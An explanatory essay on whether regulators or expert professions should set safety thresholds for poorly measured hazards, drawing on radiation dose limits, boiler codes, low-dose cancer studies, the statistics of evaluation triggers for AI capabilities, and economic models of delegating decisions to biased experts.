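# Who should set safety thresholds for a poorly measured hazard: the regulator or the expert profession?

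## What is a safety threshold, and who can set one?

United States law limits an adult's radiation dose at work to 5 rem a year. It limits the dose that a nuclear plant or other licensed operation may give a member of the public to 0.1 rem a year. The rem, a unit of radiation dose, adjusts for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches. A whole-body CT scan delivers about 1 rem, according to an Environmental Protection Agency figure in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*. Each limit is a safety threshold, meaning a level of exposure, risk or capability at which a duty, a safeguard or a prohibition begins to apply. Governments, expert bodies and companies set such thresholds for many other dangers, from workplace chemicals to the most capable AI models, and often must do so before anyone can measure the danger well.

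The Code of Federal Regulations' *Occupational dose limits for adults* sets separate radiation limits for the lens of the eye (15 rem) and the skin (50 rem). *Dose limits for individual members of the public* excludes natural background radiation and medical treatment from its limit, and lets an operator that can show a need apply for permission to go up to 0.5 rem.

Radiation specialists proposed these numbers, and a government agency decided which proposals to make law. The specialists belong to the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body that publishes recommendations. The agency is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and radioactive materials. According to the NRC's 2026 proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, the agency adopted most of the ICRP's 1977 advice in 1991,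 including a limit of 5 rem a year for workers. It set that limit so that a worker's risk of dying from a radiation-induced cancer would roughly equal the risk of death in industries without radiation.

By then the ICRP was lowering its recommended limit for workers to 2 rem a year, averaged over five years, with no single year above 5 rem. The NRC declined to adopt that limit, citing its own regulatory experience, but did adopt the ICRP's newer advice on public exposure. The NRC's limits for workers and the public both remain in force. In a July press release, *NRC Proposes Modernization of Radiation Protection Rules, Reaffirms Current Safety Standards* (2026), the agency proposed keeping both limits but dropping the rule that operators hold doses as far below them as is reasonable. Dropping that rule has drawn both support and alarm.

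### Hazards, experts and industries

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes "hazard" from "risk" in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), although everyday speech treats them as the same thing. A hazard is something that by its nature can cause harm. Risk is the chance that the hazard will harm someone or something in a stated way, and a full statement of risk also includes how bad the harm would be. A strong radioactive source in a locked steel vault is a serious hazard but a small risk. Carrying it out into a corridor makes the risk much larger without changing the hazard.

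A hazard is poorly measured when nobody can reliably estimate its harm at the level where the threshold must fall. Low-dose radiation is an example. About 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point in their lives, and David Brenner, director of Columbia University's Center for Radiological Research, told NPR that researchers are looking for a very small increase on top of that very large background.

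Regulators, such as the NRC and HSE, are public authorities with legal power to set or enforce safety rules. An expert profession consists of the people trained to study or control a hazard and the bodies through which they issue joint recommendations. For radiation, that profession is health physics, whose members measure doses and plan protection. A professional body is a society, commission or committee of experts that publishes limits or standards but is not part of government. Examples are the ICRP and its American counterpart, the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP). The NCRP holds a charter from Congress but has no power to bind anyone.

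An industry self-regulator is a different kind of organisation, funded by the companies for which it sets or enforces rules. If nuclear operators jointly paid for an office to write and enforce their safety rules, that office would be an industry self-regulator even if all its staff were health physicists.

The health physics profession is distinct from the nuclear industry, although nuclear operators employ many health physicists. Others work in universities, hospitals and government. Health physicists' standing depends on whether their peers accept their science, while operators answer to their owners for the cost of compliance, so the profession and the industry can want opposite things. For example, the ICRP cut its recommended worker limit from 5 rem to 2, which is stricter than the limit American operators had to meet then or have to meet now.

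Radiologists also had their own reasons to care about safety, because they faced the danger themselves, unlike some professions that now advise on hazards. The Institute of Medicine's *Radiation in Medicine* (1996) traces the first protection guidelines to the German Roentgen Society, which issued them in 1913 after radiologists had died. For several decades afterwards, people who worked with radiation relied mainly on professional guidelines.

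Still, company interests can influence a professional committee. *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011), from the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), warns that members may use their seats to slant a standard, or the official reading of it, for their own benefit. Its example is a dispute over boiler safety devices that reached the Supreme Court in 1982. A body's title therefore matters less than who pays for it, who picks its members and whether any one interest can control the result.

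### How a professional body's number gains force

A professional body cannot fine a company or close a plant. Its thresholds gain legal force from a public authority, which can grant it in four main ways. These are ranked from weakest to strongest by how much of the decision the professional body makes, not by how tightly the rule binds a company.

Advice is the weakest form, because a regulator can reject it, as the NRC did with the 2 rem limit. American radiation policy has long worked this way. A Federal Radiation Council, created after a review that President Eisenhower requested in 1959, was told to rely on the NCRP's expertise, but federal agencies still set the binding standards, as the Institute of Medicine notes. Relying on advice creates a practical problem when the advisers are not ready. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA*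 describes a meeting on the 2026 proposal at which an NRC official named Franovich said the agency had considered whether a peer-reviewed consensus model existed to replace its own. He indicated that the NCRP had not finished the work needed to recommend one.

Advice can also bind people without any statute. *Standard setters and public risk*, a paper commissioned by the UK's Risk and Regulation Advisory Council, describes how this happens. When lower courts decide who was at fault, they commonly look at whether the defendant followed the relevant standards or advisory documents, and insurers study the same documents. Someone who runs a park or a swimming pool may then feel obliged to follow a "voluntary" guideline, or to do more than it requires.

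A public authority gives a number set by a profession firmer standing when it copies a fixed edition of a standard into law. The best-known American example began in March 1905, when a boiler exploded at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. Massachusetts set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its boiler laws in 1908, according to *140 Years and Counting* by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). ASME formed its own boiler code committee in 1911 and published its first code in 1915. The state therefore acted before the profession, which added a single code that many governments could share.

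They did share it. In its history of the code, ASME reports that 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province have adopted parts of it by law. The first edition had 114 small pages, and the 2001 edition had more than 16,000. Over 800 volunteers maintain the code, chosen for their expertise in fields such as metallurgy, chemistry and structural engineering. No state boiler board could easily assemble such a group. Not all the volunteers are disinterested, since ASME built the system to involve manufacturers and users of boilers. But ASME is not a trade association, and a Department of Justice complaint described its membership as mainly professional mechanical engineers.

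In *Standards Adopted*, the Code of Massachusetts Regulations now names the 2019 edition of the ASME code. When a rule names an edition, ASME's later changes have no force until the state adopts them. The state keeps the final say, but its law can fall behind the profession's current thinking. Boilers are well suited to this kind of borrowing because engineers can load a vessel until it bursts and measure the pressure it withstood, so a state that adopts their number is mostly adopting a measurement. No equivalent test is possible for a small dose of radiation.

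The outside body decides more when the law presumes that anyone who meets its standard has complied. The European Union does this through harmonised standards. EU legislation sets "essential safety requirements" in general terms, and the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) writes voluntary technical specifications that show how to meet them. *Standard setters and public risk* explains that a manufacturer that follows the harmonised standard can rely on it as evidence that its product meets the legal requirement. The manufacturer may prove safety another way, but that is usually more work and less certain, so following the standard becomes the normal way to comply. CEN is a standards organisation, not a profession, but a legislature could give a professional body's limits the same status.

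Under full delegation, the law requires companies to follow whatever the outside body decides, including its future decisions. Clear examples are hard to find, but one sentence in the Code of Massachusetts Regulations comes close. It requires manufacturers to build boilers to ASME or other recognised engineering standards "in effect at the time of the manufacture". On its own, this sentence would let ASME change the state's rules by revising its own code. But the same regulation ties its references to the listed editions unless it clearly states otherwise, so the extent of the delegation is uncertain.

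Kansas handed over the narrower power to decide which firms could do a job. *North Amer. Safety Valve Industries v. Wolgast* (1987), a federal district court case, involved a company that reset safety valves. The defendant read the inspection code that Kansas had adopted as requiring a "VR" stamp on each reset valve before anyone could install it in the state. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, a private association, controlled the stamp and had not authorised the company to use it, so on that reading its decision was enough to keep the valves out of Kansas. According to the Department of Justice, however, the association's members were the chief boiler inspectors of states and cities, so public officials were exercising the power through a private body.

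### The American and European policies on borrowing

In the United States, the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless this would be unlawful or "otherwise impractical". An agency that chooses a different standard must send its reasons to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the executive branch. *U.S. Standards System*, an online guide, reports about 6,000 references to private-sector standards in federal regulations.

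The preference still leaves agencies considerable discretion. Congress described the borrowed standards as a means to policy objectives that the agencies determine. *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), which tells agencies how to apply the policy, defines "impractical" to include any standard that would fail to serve an agency's regulatory needs. The agency makes that judgement, and it may also keep an old edition if the benefits of a new one would not justify the added costs.

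OMB also limits the preference to voluntary consensus bodies, which must be open to interested parties, give objections a fair hearing, offer an appeals process and seek general agreement, with no single interest dominating. A closed committee of scientists does not qualify, however good its science. Agencies may still use its work, but the preference does not apply to it.

In the circular, the Office of Management and Budget advises that mainly empirical standards for units, terms and test methods ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards that include less objective factors. The dose at which a worker must stop would therefore need more scrutiny than a procedure for reading a radiation badge, because the choice of 5 rem involved a comparison with deaths in other industries as well as a measurement. Agencies are thus meant to defer least to outside experts where a threshold depends most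 on judgement.

EU legislators set the essential requirement before a standard is written and leave the technical detail to the standards organisation, whereas an American agency typically decides whether to adopt a finished standard. A public authority chooses the aim in both systems, but if the legal requirement is as general as "safe", whoever sets the numerical threshold also decides much of the aim.

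### Two answers

People who would leave thresholds to the expert profession argue that it knows more and acts faster than a regulator. Those who study a hazard, they say, understand it best and can catch one another's errors. A regulator has to rely on their knowledge anyway, and its procedures then add years. American radiation rules still rest largely on the ICRP's 1977 advice, which the ICRP has since revised twice. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work in 2002 on an update to match what became the ICRP's 2007 recommendations, and abandoned it in 2016. They conclude that a limit experts can correct promptly protects people better than one that only an agency can change.

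The first argument for the regulator is accountability. A threshold determines who must live with a danger and who pays to reduce it, and the people affected need someone they can question, challenge in court or remove through elections. HSE describes a tolerable risk as one that society as a whole is willing to live with in return for certain benefits, and specialists in a single hazard have no special authority to speak for society. A regulator can also compare that hazard with other dangers and with the good that an activity does. *Standard setters and public risk* argues that unless experts in those benefits take part, standards will tilt towards minimising risk and sacrifice benefits that might include health itself.

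## When a hazard is poorly measured, how much of the threshold is fact and how much is choice?

When a hazard is poorly measured, the measurements rule out some thresholds but leave a wide range of others, and someone has to choose within that range. If a threshold were simply a measurement, the people who measure best would be the natural ones to set it, but it also depends on that choice.

Measurement usually fails because the effect is too small to detect against the background, the event is too rare for anyone to have counted it, or the technology is too new to have a record.

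### Small effects against a large background

About 20% of Americans die of a solid cancer (any cancer other than blood cancers such as leukaemia), according to a figure the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cites in its 2026 proposal. Suppose researchers follow two matched groups of 100,000 people each for life, and everyone in one group receives 100 millisieverts (mSv) of radiation. That dose equals 10 rem, or two years of exposure at the American limit for workers. Data from survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan suggest that it raises cancer deaths by about 5%, so the unexposed group would have about 20,000 deaths from solid cancer and the exposed group about 21,000.

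Chance alone would often make two such groups differ by 100 or 200 deaths, so an extra 1,000 would stand out. At 10 mSv there would be only about 100 extra deaths, which chance could easily hide. *Importance of Engaging in Dialogue with the Population after a Nuclear Accident*, which draws on a United Nations committee's work, also gives 100,000 people per group as the size needed to detect the effect of 100 mSv. It adds that a real study would probably need more, because real groups never match perfectly.

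The lower the dose, the more people a study needs to detect its harm. If harm is proportional to dose, the extra deaths grow with the number of people multiplied by the dose, while chance variation grows with the square root of the number of people. Keeping the same ratio of signal to noise therefore requires a number of people proportional to one over the dose squared. *Cancer risks attributable to low doses of ionizing radiation* (Brenner, Doll and colleagues, 2003) gives an example. If 500 people were enough to measure the effect of 1,000 mSv, a study would need 50,000 people at 100 mSv and about 5 million at 10 mSv. At 1 mSv, the American annual limit for the public, it would need 500 million, more than the population of the United States.

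Since then, a very large study has extended direct evidence to lower doses. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) reports on INWORKS, which pools radiation badge records from 309,932 nuclear workers in France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Over an average follow-up of nearly 35 years, 28,089 of them died of solid cancer. The death rate from solid cancer rose by 52% per gray of accumulated dose. A gray is a unit of absorbed energy and, for the radiation in question, roughly equals 1,000 mSv. Few workers received close to a gray. The average dose was 17.7 milligrays (mGy), at which the same slope gives an increase of about 0.9%.

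The researchers repeated the calculation using only lower accumulated doses:

| Doses included | Increase in solid-cancer death rate per gray | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All doses | 52% | 27% to 77% |
| 0–100 mGy | 112% | 45% to 180% |
| 0–50 mGy | 138% | 20% to 260% |
| 0–20 mGy | 130% | −133% to 406% |

As the dose falls, the estimated risk per gray does not shrink, but the uncertainty grows quickly. Below 20 mGy, the results are compatible with no harm, a benefit, or a risk nearly eight times the overall estimate.

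Idaho National Laboratory's *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards* instead concludes that studies have consistently found no statistically significant harm below 100 mSv at low dose rates. The INWORKS result for 0–100 mGy contradicts that, because its whole confidence interval lies above zero. The conclusion does fit the INWORKS result below 20 mGy, but the lack of a significant result doesn't establish safety when a study is too small to detect harm.

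INWORKS has weaknesses that adding more workers would not fix. The researchers had no smoking records for individuals, so they checked for the effect of smoking indirectly, by leaving out lung cancer. The estimate fell only to 46% per gray, which suggests that smoking does not explain the result. Richard Wakeford, an epidemiologist, objected that the estimates vary between groups of workers. Those hired before 1958 showed an increase of 20% per gray, with an interval that included zero, while those hired later showed 122%. Richardson, Laurier and colleagues (2025), in *Worker studies and their interpretation*, reply that the groups differ in birth year and probably in smoking habits, so nobody should expect identical figures. They are still testing that explanation. Meanwhile, anyone who uses the study to protect today's workers must decide whether the average or the later group is the better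 guide.

The overall estimate does agree with evidence from a very different population. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *INWORKS* lists it beside an estimate of 44% per gray from a 2022 analysis of the atomic-bomb survivors. More data are coming from the Million Person Study, which covers a million American workers and veterans, according to ORISE, a US Department of Energy institute that helps run it. But under the inverse-square rule, tripling the number of people lowers the smallest detectable dose by less than half.

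### Several curves through the same data

Where doses are too low to study directly, researchers extend the dose-response curve, the relation between how much of a hazard people are exposed to and how much harm follows. Brenner and colleagues describe five shapes that could all fit the data from higher doses:

- A straight line down to zero, so that a tenth of the dose carries a tenth of the risk. This is the linear no-threshold model (LNT).
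- A threshold curve, with no risk at all below some dose.
- A hormetic curve, on which small doses reduce the normal rate of disease.
- A curve that makes low doses more dangerous than a straight line predicts.
- A curve that makes them less dangerous than a straight line predicts, but not harmless.

The linear no-threshold (LNT) model is standard among regulators, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Basis for Radiation Protection* (2022). The case for it starts with studies of children whose mothers had X-rays during pregnancy, which found extra cancers at about 10 mGy. At that dose, one electron track or at most a few will cross a typical cell nucleus, too far apart to do damage jointly. At a tenth of the dose, tracks cross about a tenth as many cells, but each of those cells suffers the same kind of damage and has the same means of repair. The number of extra cancers should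 therefore also fall to about a tenth.

This argument depends on damaged cells acting independently. If they influence one another, or if the body repairs damage better when there is less of it, the line could bend. *Hazards of ionising radiation*, a 1995 review, supports the linear model down to about 10 mGy but concludes that human studies cannot show whether repair greatly reduces the effect of tiny doses.

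The rival curves have some evidence too. After radiotherapy, sarcomas (cancers of connective tissue) appear near the heavily irradiated area but not in distant organs that received little radiation, which fits a threshold. Evidence for hormesis is more mixed. In one experiment that Brenner and colleagues cite, 138 mice given a dose of 500 mGy lived an average of 50 days longer than untreated mice. In another experiment, 1,390 mice of a different strain lived 75 days less after the same dose. *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* describes similarly conflicting results in people. Residents of Misasa, a Japanese spa town with radioactive radon gas, had lower cancer mortality than the national average, but a later study that compared residents by the radon level in their homes found no difference.

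LNT is more cautious than a threshold, but it would underestimate the danger if the true curve rose steeply at low doses. Both the atomic-bomb data and INWORKS contain hints of that shape. Brenner and colleagues expect LNT to understate some cancer risks and overstate others, but still consider it the most reasonable general assumption.

When a threshold is extrapolated from test results, the choice of curve can matter more than any other step. Majone (1982), in *The Uncertain Logic of Standard Setting*, describes how toxicologists extend a curve from animal tests to calculate a "virtually safe dose" of a cancer-causing chemical, at which the chance of harm is below some very small number. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration found that changing the curve could change this dose more than 100,000-fold. Often the competing curves fitted the test results equally well.

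### Rare events and new technologies

If engineers test a safety valve 1,000 times and it never fails, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. If the valve fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, engineers would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

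Majone's figures for animal tests follow the same logic. If none of 1,000 animals develops a tumour, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3 per 1,000, at 90% confidence. Lowering that limit to 2 per million, at 99.9% confidence, would take more than 3 million animals. Laboratories usually have about 50 animals for each dose, so they use very large doses to make any effect visible. Somebody must then choose a curve to extrapolate from those doses to the ones people receive.

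The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble real use. A thousand tests of a valve in a clean laboratory reveal little about how it behaves after ten years of rust.

New technologies may have no relevant trials at all. Majone notes that some toxic effects become evident only after 20 or 30 years, so a substance introduced five years ago cannot have a reassuring record, however many people have handled it. Similarly, when Brenner and colleagues wrote about radiation in 2003, nearly six decades after the atomic bombings, almost half of the survivors in the main study were still alive and their lifetime cancer risk was still unknown. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have to choose safeguards for a new model before it is widely used.

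### Where the choices enter

Setting a threshold takes four steps: choosing the harm to prevent, choosing a curve to relate exposure to that harm, adding a safety margin, and deciding how much risk to tolerate. Each step depends partly on evidence and partly on judgment.

The same biology can lead to very different limits, depending on what counts as harm. Majone explains that Western toxicologists accepted an exposure if the body's normal defences could cope with it. Soviet toxicologists counted any detectable change from the normal state as a potential threat to health, including subtle changes in an animal's reflexes, because they wanted to keep the body's defences in reserve for unexpected dangers. Majone considers both positions reasonable, yet the Soviet approach led to much stricter official limits. Standard setters must also decide whom to protect. A chemical limit that protects a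 healthy adult may not protect someone with asthma, and a fetus is more sensitive to radiation than an adult worker.

The curve is the most scientific of the four choices, because evidence and biological theory make some shapes more plausible than others, but they don't fully determine which to use. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its current radiation rules in 1991, it acknowledged that nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer. It used the linear no-threshold (LNT) model "as a policy matter", in the absence of convincing evidence for a threshold.

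Discovering a threshold would not remove the need for judgement either. The commission's 2026 proposal cites an analysis that found any threshold for radiation-induced cancer would be no higher than 1 rem. The 5 rem limit for workers would be above that, so someone would still have to decide how much risk a worker may bear.

Safety margins often come from rules of thumb. A common one requires that test animals show no ill effects at 100 times the likely human dose. Its defenders get 100 by assuming that people may be ten times as sensitive as the animals and that some people may be ten times as sensitive as others. Majone calls this reasoning speculative and asks how anyone would justify the factors of 50 and 500 that toxicologists also use. A standard setter who always took the most cautious option would end up allowing no exposure, because there is always a more sensitive species to test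 or a more pessimistic dose-response curve to draw.

The tolerable risk is the clearest value judgement. Majone reports that the Food and Drug Administration used a lifetime risk of one in a million to define a virtually safe dose, while many toxicologists preferred one in 100 million. On a straight-line curve, the toxicologists' figure makes the limit 100 times stricter. The radiation limit for workers is 50 times the limit for the public, although both rest on the same model of harm. The comparison with deaths in other industries applies only to workers. The public limit keeps a plant's contribution below the natural variation in background radiation, as Greenwald (2026) explains for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that advocates nuclear power. Both comparisons are sensible, but radiation science does not require either one. Breakthrough Journal's *How to Regulate Radiation Exposure*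 argues that replacing LNT would take decades of work and would not settle the dispute over acceptable risk.

### Questions that science cannot settle

In *Science and trans-science*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972) used the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can put to science but that science cannot answer. His best-known example is the effect of low-dose radiation on mutation in mice. High-dose experiments had shown that about 30 roentgens of X-rays (roughly 30 rem) doubled the mutation rate. If the effect was linear, 0.15 rem would raise the rate by half a per cent. Testing that directly, at 95% confidence, would take about 8 billion mice. Weinberg also classed the probability of extremely unlikely accidents as trans-scientific. He thought scientists had a duty to make clear where their science ended.

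A letter to the journal that published the essay, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, pointed out that Weinberg had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. A temporary threshold with a review date makes sense when better evidence is likely, but otherwise the chosen assumption may have to stand for a long time. Low-dose radiation raises both kinds of question. Worker studies have provided direct evidence below 100 mGy, but no feasible study of people could measure the effect of 1 mGy.

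Some philosophers argue that values enter even where science can answer the question. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, a sensible person would demand much stronger evidence that a drug has no toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defect. Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

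Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable each one is and let others decide what to do. This division of labour may work for a well-measured hazard. But Rudner had already argued that scientists who report a probability must first accept that it is correct, which again requires deciding how much evidence is enough.

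Heather Douglas strengthened Rudner's argument in 2000 by examining decisions made during the research. In studies of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, pathologists examined slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting doubtful slides as cancer makes a dangerous chemical less likely to escape notice, but it also makes unnecessary regulation more likely. The pathologists have made this trade-off before a regulator receives a probability. Douglas argues that values may help to decide how much evidence is enough, but cannot replace evidence.

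INWORKS reports 90% confidence intervals, which are common in radiation research. For doses of 0–50 mGy, the interval runs from 20% to 260% per gray, so it excludes zero. A 95% interval, which is usual in many other fields, would reach about zero. Researchers could therefore describe the same deaths as evidence of harm under one convention and as inconclusive under the other.

Starting assumptions have a similar effect. The National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements reviewed recent studies in its Commentary 27 and found them compatible with continued use of LNT. *A critical evaluation of the NCRP COMMENTARY 27 endorsement* objects that the council treated LNT as the null hypothesis, the assumption that stands until evidence overturns it, and so placed the burden of proof on sceptics. The objection is fair, but assuming a threshold would place the burden on LNT's supporters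 instead, and weak data usually leave either starting assumption in place.

### The Red Book's division of labour

In 1983 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, proposed a way to keep facts and choices apart. Its report *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, known as the Red Book, distinguished risk assessment from risk management. Assessors identify the hazard, estimate the dose-response curve and people's exposure, and combine the results into a description of the risk. Managers then decide what to do about it, considering costs, law and public concerns. The aim was to stop officials from adjusting the science to suit a decision they had already made. The council did not recommend placing the two tasks in separate organisations.

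One objection to this split is that assessment and management are not fully separate. An assessor who cannot tell which curve is right has to pick one, and that choice may change the estimated risk more than anything the manager does later. The manager also influences the assessment. A manager who asks only about cancer, for example, will not receive an assessment of damage to the nervous system.

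The Red Book identified dozens of points at which assessors had to choose between plausible assumptions, and it accepted that policy would affect those choices. It recommended that agencies write guidelines in advance stating which assumption to use when the evidence doesn't settle the question. Written defaults let outsiders see and challenge the value judgements, and they prevent an assessor from switching dose-response curves to favour a particular company. However, agencies may keep using a default after newer evidence has undermined it.

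Majone had reached a compatible conclusion a year earlier. When the facts are uncertain and people disagree about goals, nobody can show that a threshold is correct by pointing to its results, so its legitimacy depends on how the standard setters reached it, including whether people with different viewpoints could test their assumptions.

### Choosing a trigger for an imprecise test

Even when everyone agrees which harm to prevent and where it begins, setting a threshold still involves a choice. Suppose a test scores AI models on a dangerous ability, and danger begins at a true score of 60. The test has a standard error of 8, so if evaluators tested one model many times, the results would form a bell curve around its true score, with about two-thirds of them within 8 points. The evaluators must choose a trigger, the measured score at which stronger safeguards begin.

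Setting the trigger at 60 looks natural, but it would miss half of all models whose true score is exactly 60, because half of their results would fall below it. To miss only 5%, the evaluators must lower the trigger by 1.645 standard errors, to 60 − (1.645 × 8) = 46.8. To miss only 1%, they must lower it by 2.326 standard errors, to 41.4. Each reduction catches more harmless models, such as those with a true score of 40:

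| Trigger | Dangerous models missed (true score 60) | Harmless models flagged (true score 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 0.6% |
| 46.8 | 5% | 20% |
| 41.4 | 1% | 43% |

A more precise test would make the choice easier. With a standard error of 4, the triggers that miss 5% and 1% of dangerous models would be 53.4 and 50.7, and either would flag fewer than 1% of the harmless models. With a standard error of 8, the evaluators face a serious trade-off between missing dangerous models and flagging harmless ones.

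Suppose dangerous and harmless models are equally common. For every 100 of each, moving the trigger from 46.8 to 41.4 catches four more dangerous models and flags about 23 more harmless ones. The move is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous model is at least six times as bad as holding back a harmless one. If harmless models are nine times as common, missing a dangerous one must be more than 50 times as bad. Evaluators can measure the test's error, and with enough experience they may learn how common dangerous models are, but they cannot measure how many needless delays are worth accepting to catch one more dangerous model.

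## When does expert knowledge justify handing over the decision?

Letting experts set a threshold brings both their knowledge and their preferences into the decision. Economists have modelled this trade-off since the early 1980s and derived precise conditions under which the knowledge justifies handing over the decision. These conditions depend on how far the experts' preferences differ from the public's and on how much the experts know, which may not be much when the hazard is poorly measured.

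### Deciding alone, asking for advice or letting go

Suppose the best threshold for some hazard, from the public's point of view, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. An expert knows exactly what it is, while the regulator knows only the range. The loss is the square of the gap between the chosen threshold and the best one, so an error of 0.2 is four times as bad as an error of 0.1. The expert also has a bias, *b*, and always prefers a threshold that is *b* too high. For an exposure limit, this makes the expert too lenient, but the arithmetic is the same for an expert who is too strict.

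A regulator who decides alone does best by choosing the middle of the scale, 0.5, which gives an average loss of 1/12, or 0.083. If the regulator hands over the decision, the expert always sets the threshold too high by a bias *b*, which gives a loss of *b*². When *b* is 0.1, the loss is only 0.010.

If the regulator asks for advice but keeps the decision, the expert's bias makes the advice less informative. If the regulator believed every report, the expert would add 0.1 to each one. A regulator who expected this would subtract 0.1, the expert would add more to compensate, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the expert can, in effect, reveal only which of several ranges contains the truth. The advice becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more alike.

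With a bias of 0.1, the expert can credibly report only whether the best threshold is below or above 0.3. A regulator who hears "below" chooses the middle of that range, 0.15, and one who hears "above" chooses 0.65. The dividing line is 0.3 because an expert who knows the best threshold is exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, and so gains nothing by misreporting. The average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or 0.031.

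| Who decides | Average loss at *b* = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| The expert | 0.010 |
| The regulator, after the best informative advice | 0.031 |
| The regulator alone | 0.083 |

The regulator therefore does best by handing over the decision, even though everyone knows that the expert will miss the right answer every time. In this example, handing over beats both alternatives at any bias below 0.289, the square root of 1/12. Advice becomes worthless at a lower bias, 0.25. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that a decision maker should prefer delegation to advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision maker's own uncertainty.

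Dessein also found that keeping a right of veto usually leaves the decision maker worse off, unless its conflict with the experts is extreme. Governments rarely give up that right, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used it when it rejected the 2 rem limit for workers. Experts who expect a veto have a reason to propose what will pass instead of what they think is right.

### When the expert knows only part of the answer

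Poor measurement makes both the regulator and the expert more uncertain, so it does not necessarily strengthen the case for delegation. The example assumes that the expert knows the best threshold exactly. The calculation below extends it to a partly informed expert. This calculation is a simple illustration worked out for this question, not a result from the economic literature.

Suppose the expert's knowledge explains only a share *k* of the variance in the best threshold. At *k* = 1 the expert knows the answer, and at *k* = 0 the expert knows no more than the regulator. Handing over now costs *b*² for the bias plus (1 − *k*)/12 for what the expert doesn't know. Deciding alone still costs 1/12. Handing over is therefore better only when

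*b*² < *k*/12.

When the expert knows everything, the regulator can tolerate a bias of up to 0.289. The limit falls to 0.144 at *k* = 0.25 and to 0.091 at *k* = 0.1. An expert with a bias of 0.1 was easily the best choice in the original example, but at *k* = 0.1 the same expert produces an average loss of 0.085, slightly worse than the 0.083 from choosing the middle of the scale. Experts may know far more about a hazard than anyone else and still not know enough to make up for a modest bias.

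Regulators have biases as well. An agency that takes the blame for every visible death, but never for a useful product that fails to appear, may set its limits too strictly. An agency with a duty to promote an industry may set them too loosely, a worry that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. If the regulator's threshold is off by *r* on average, deciding alone costs 1/12 + *r*², and the condition for handing over becomes

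*b*² − *r*² < *k*/12.

With *k* at 0.1, the tolerable bias in the expert rises from 0.091 when the regulator is unbiased to 0.135 when the regulator's bias is 0.1. If the regulator is at least as biased as the expert, handing over the decision is better as long as the expert knows anything at all. Supporters of the professions can therefore make their case without claiming that experts know much, if they can show that regulators are more biased. A legislature would have to make that comparison, because a biased regulator is a poor judge of its own bias.

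These formulas treat an error on the lenient side as no worse than an equal error on the strict side, which is hard to accept when too strict a limit costs money and too lenient a limit could start an epidemic. They also assume that one expert, whose bias everyone knows, makes a single decision. In a real profession, members disagree, nobody knows the profession's overall bias, and a limit that is wrong this year may be corrected the next.

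They also assume that experts know how little they know, but overconfidence can do more damage than ignorance. Suppose an expert has no useful information but mistakes a random signal for the exact answer. The average loss doubles to 0.167, before counting any bias, so the regulator would have done much better by guessing.

In later models, the case for delegation depends on the kind of decision and the expert's information. In *Accept or Reject*, the decision maker can only choose yes or no and has no information of their own, so advice and delegation lead to the same outcome. Dessein's argument for delegation may therefore apply better to setting a numerical limit than to deciding whether one reactor or one drug may go ahead. Agastya, Bag and Chakraborty (2014), in *Communication and authority with a partially informed expert*, found that when the expert is only partly informed, delegation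 is not always better, even if the expert and the decision maker have nearly identical preferences. *Informational control and organizational design* reverses Dessein's ranking for cases where the decision maker can limit how precise the expert's information is.

Much of the useful research on a poorly measured hazard has yet to be done, so it also matters what experts choose to study. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* shows that an expert who will make the decision learns what serves the expert's own aims. An expert who can only advise knows that the decision maker will discount self-serving information, and under some conditions this leads the expert to do research that is equally useful to both of them. A regulator that hands over the decision may therefore also lose influence over what experts study.

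### Do experts' views depend on who employs them?

Nobody can measure an expert's bias directly without knowing the best threshold, but surveys can show whether people with similar training give different answers depending on where they work.

*Intuitive toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) compared toxicologists' judgements of chemical risks with those of the public. The two groups differed greatly, but so did toxicologists working in industry, universities and government. Toxicologists were also sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effect on human health.

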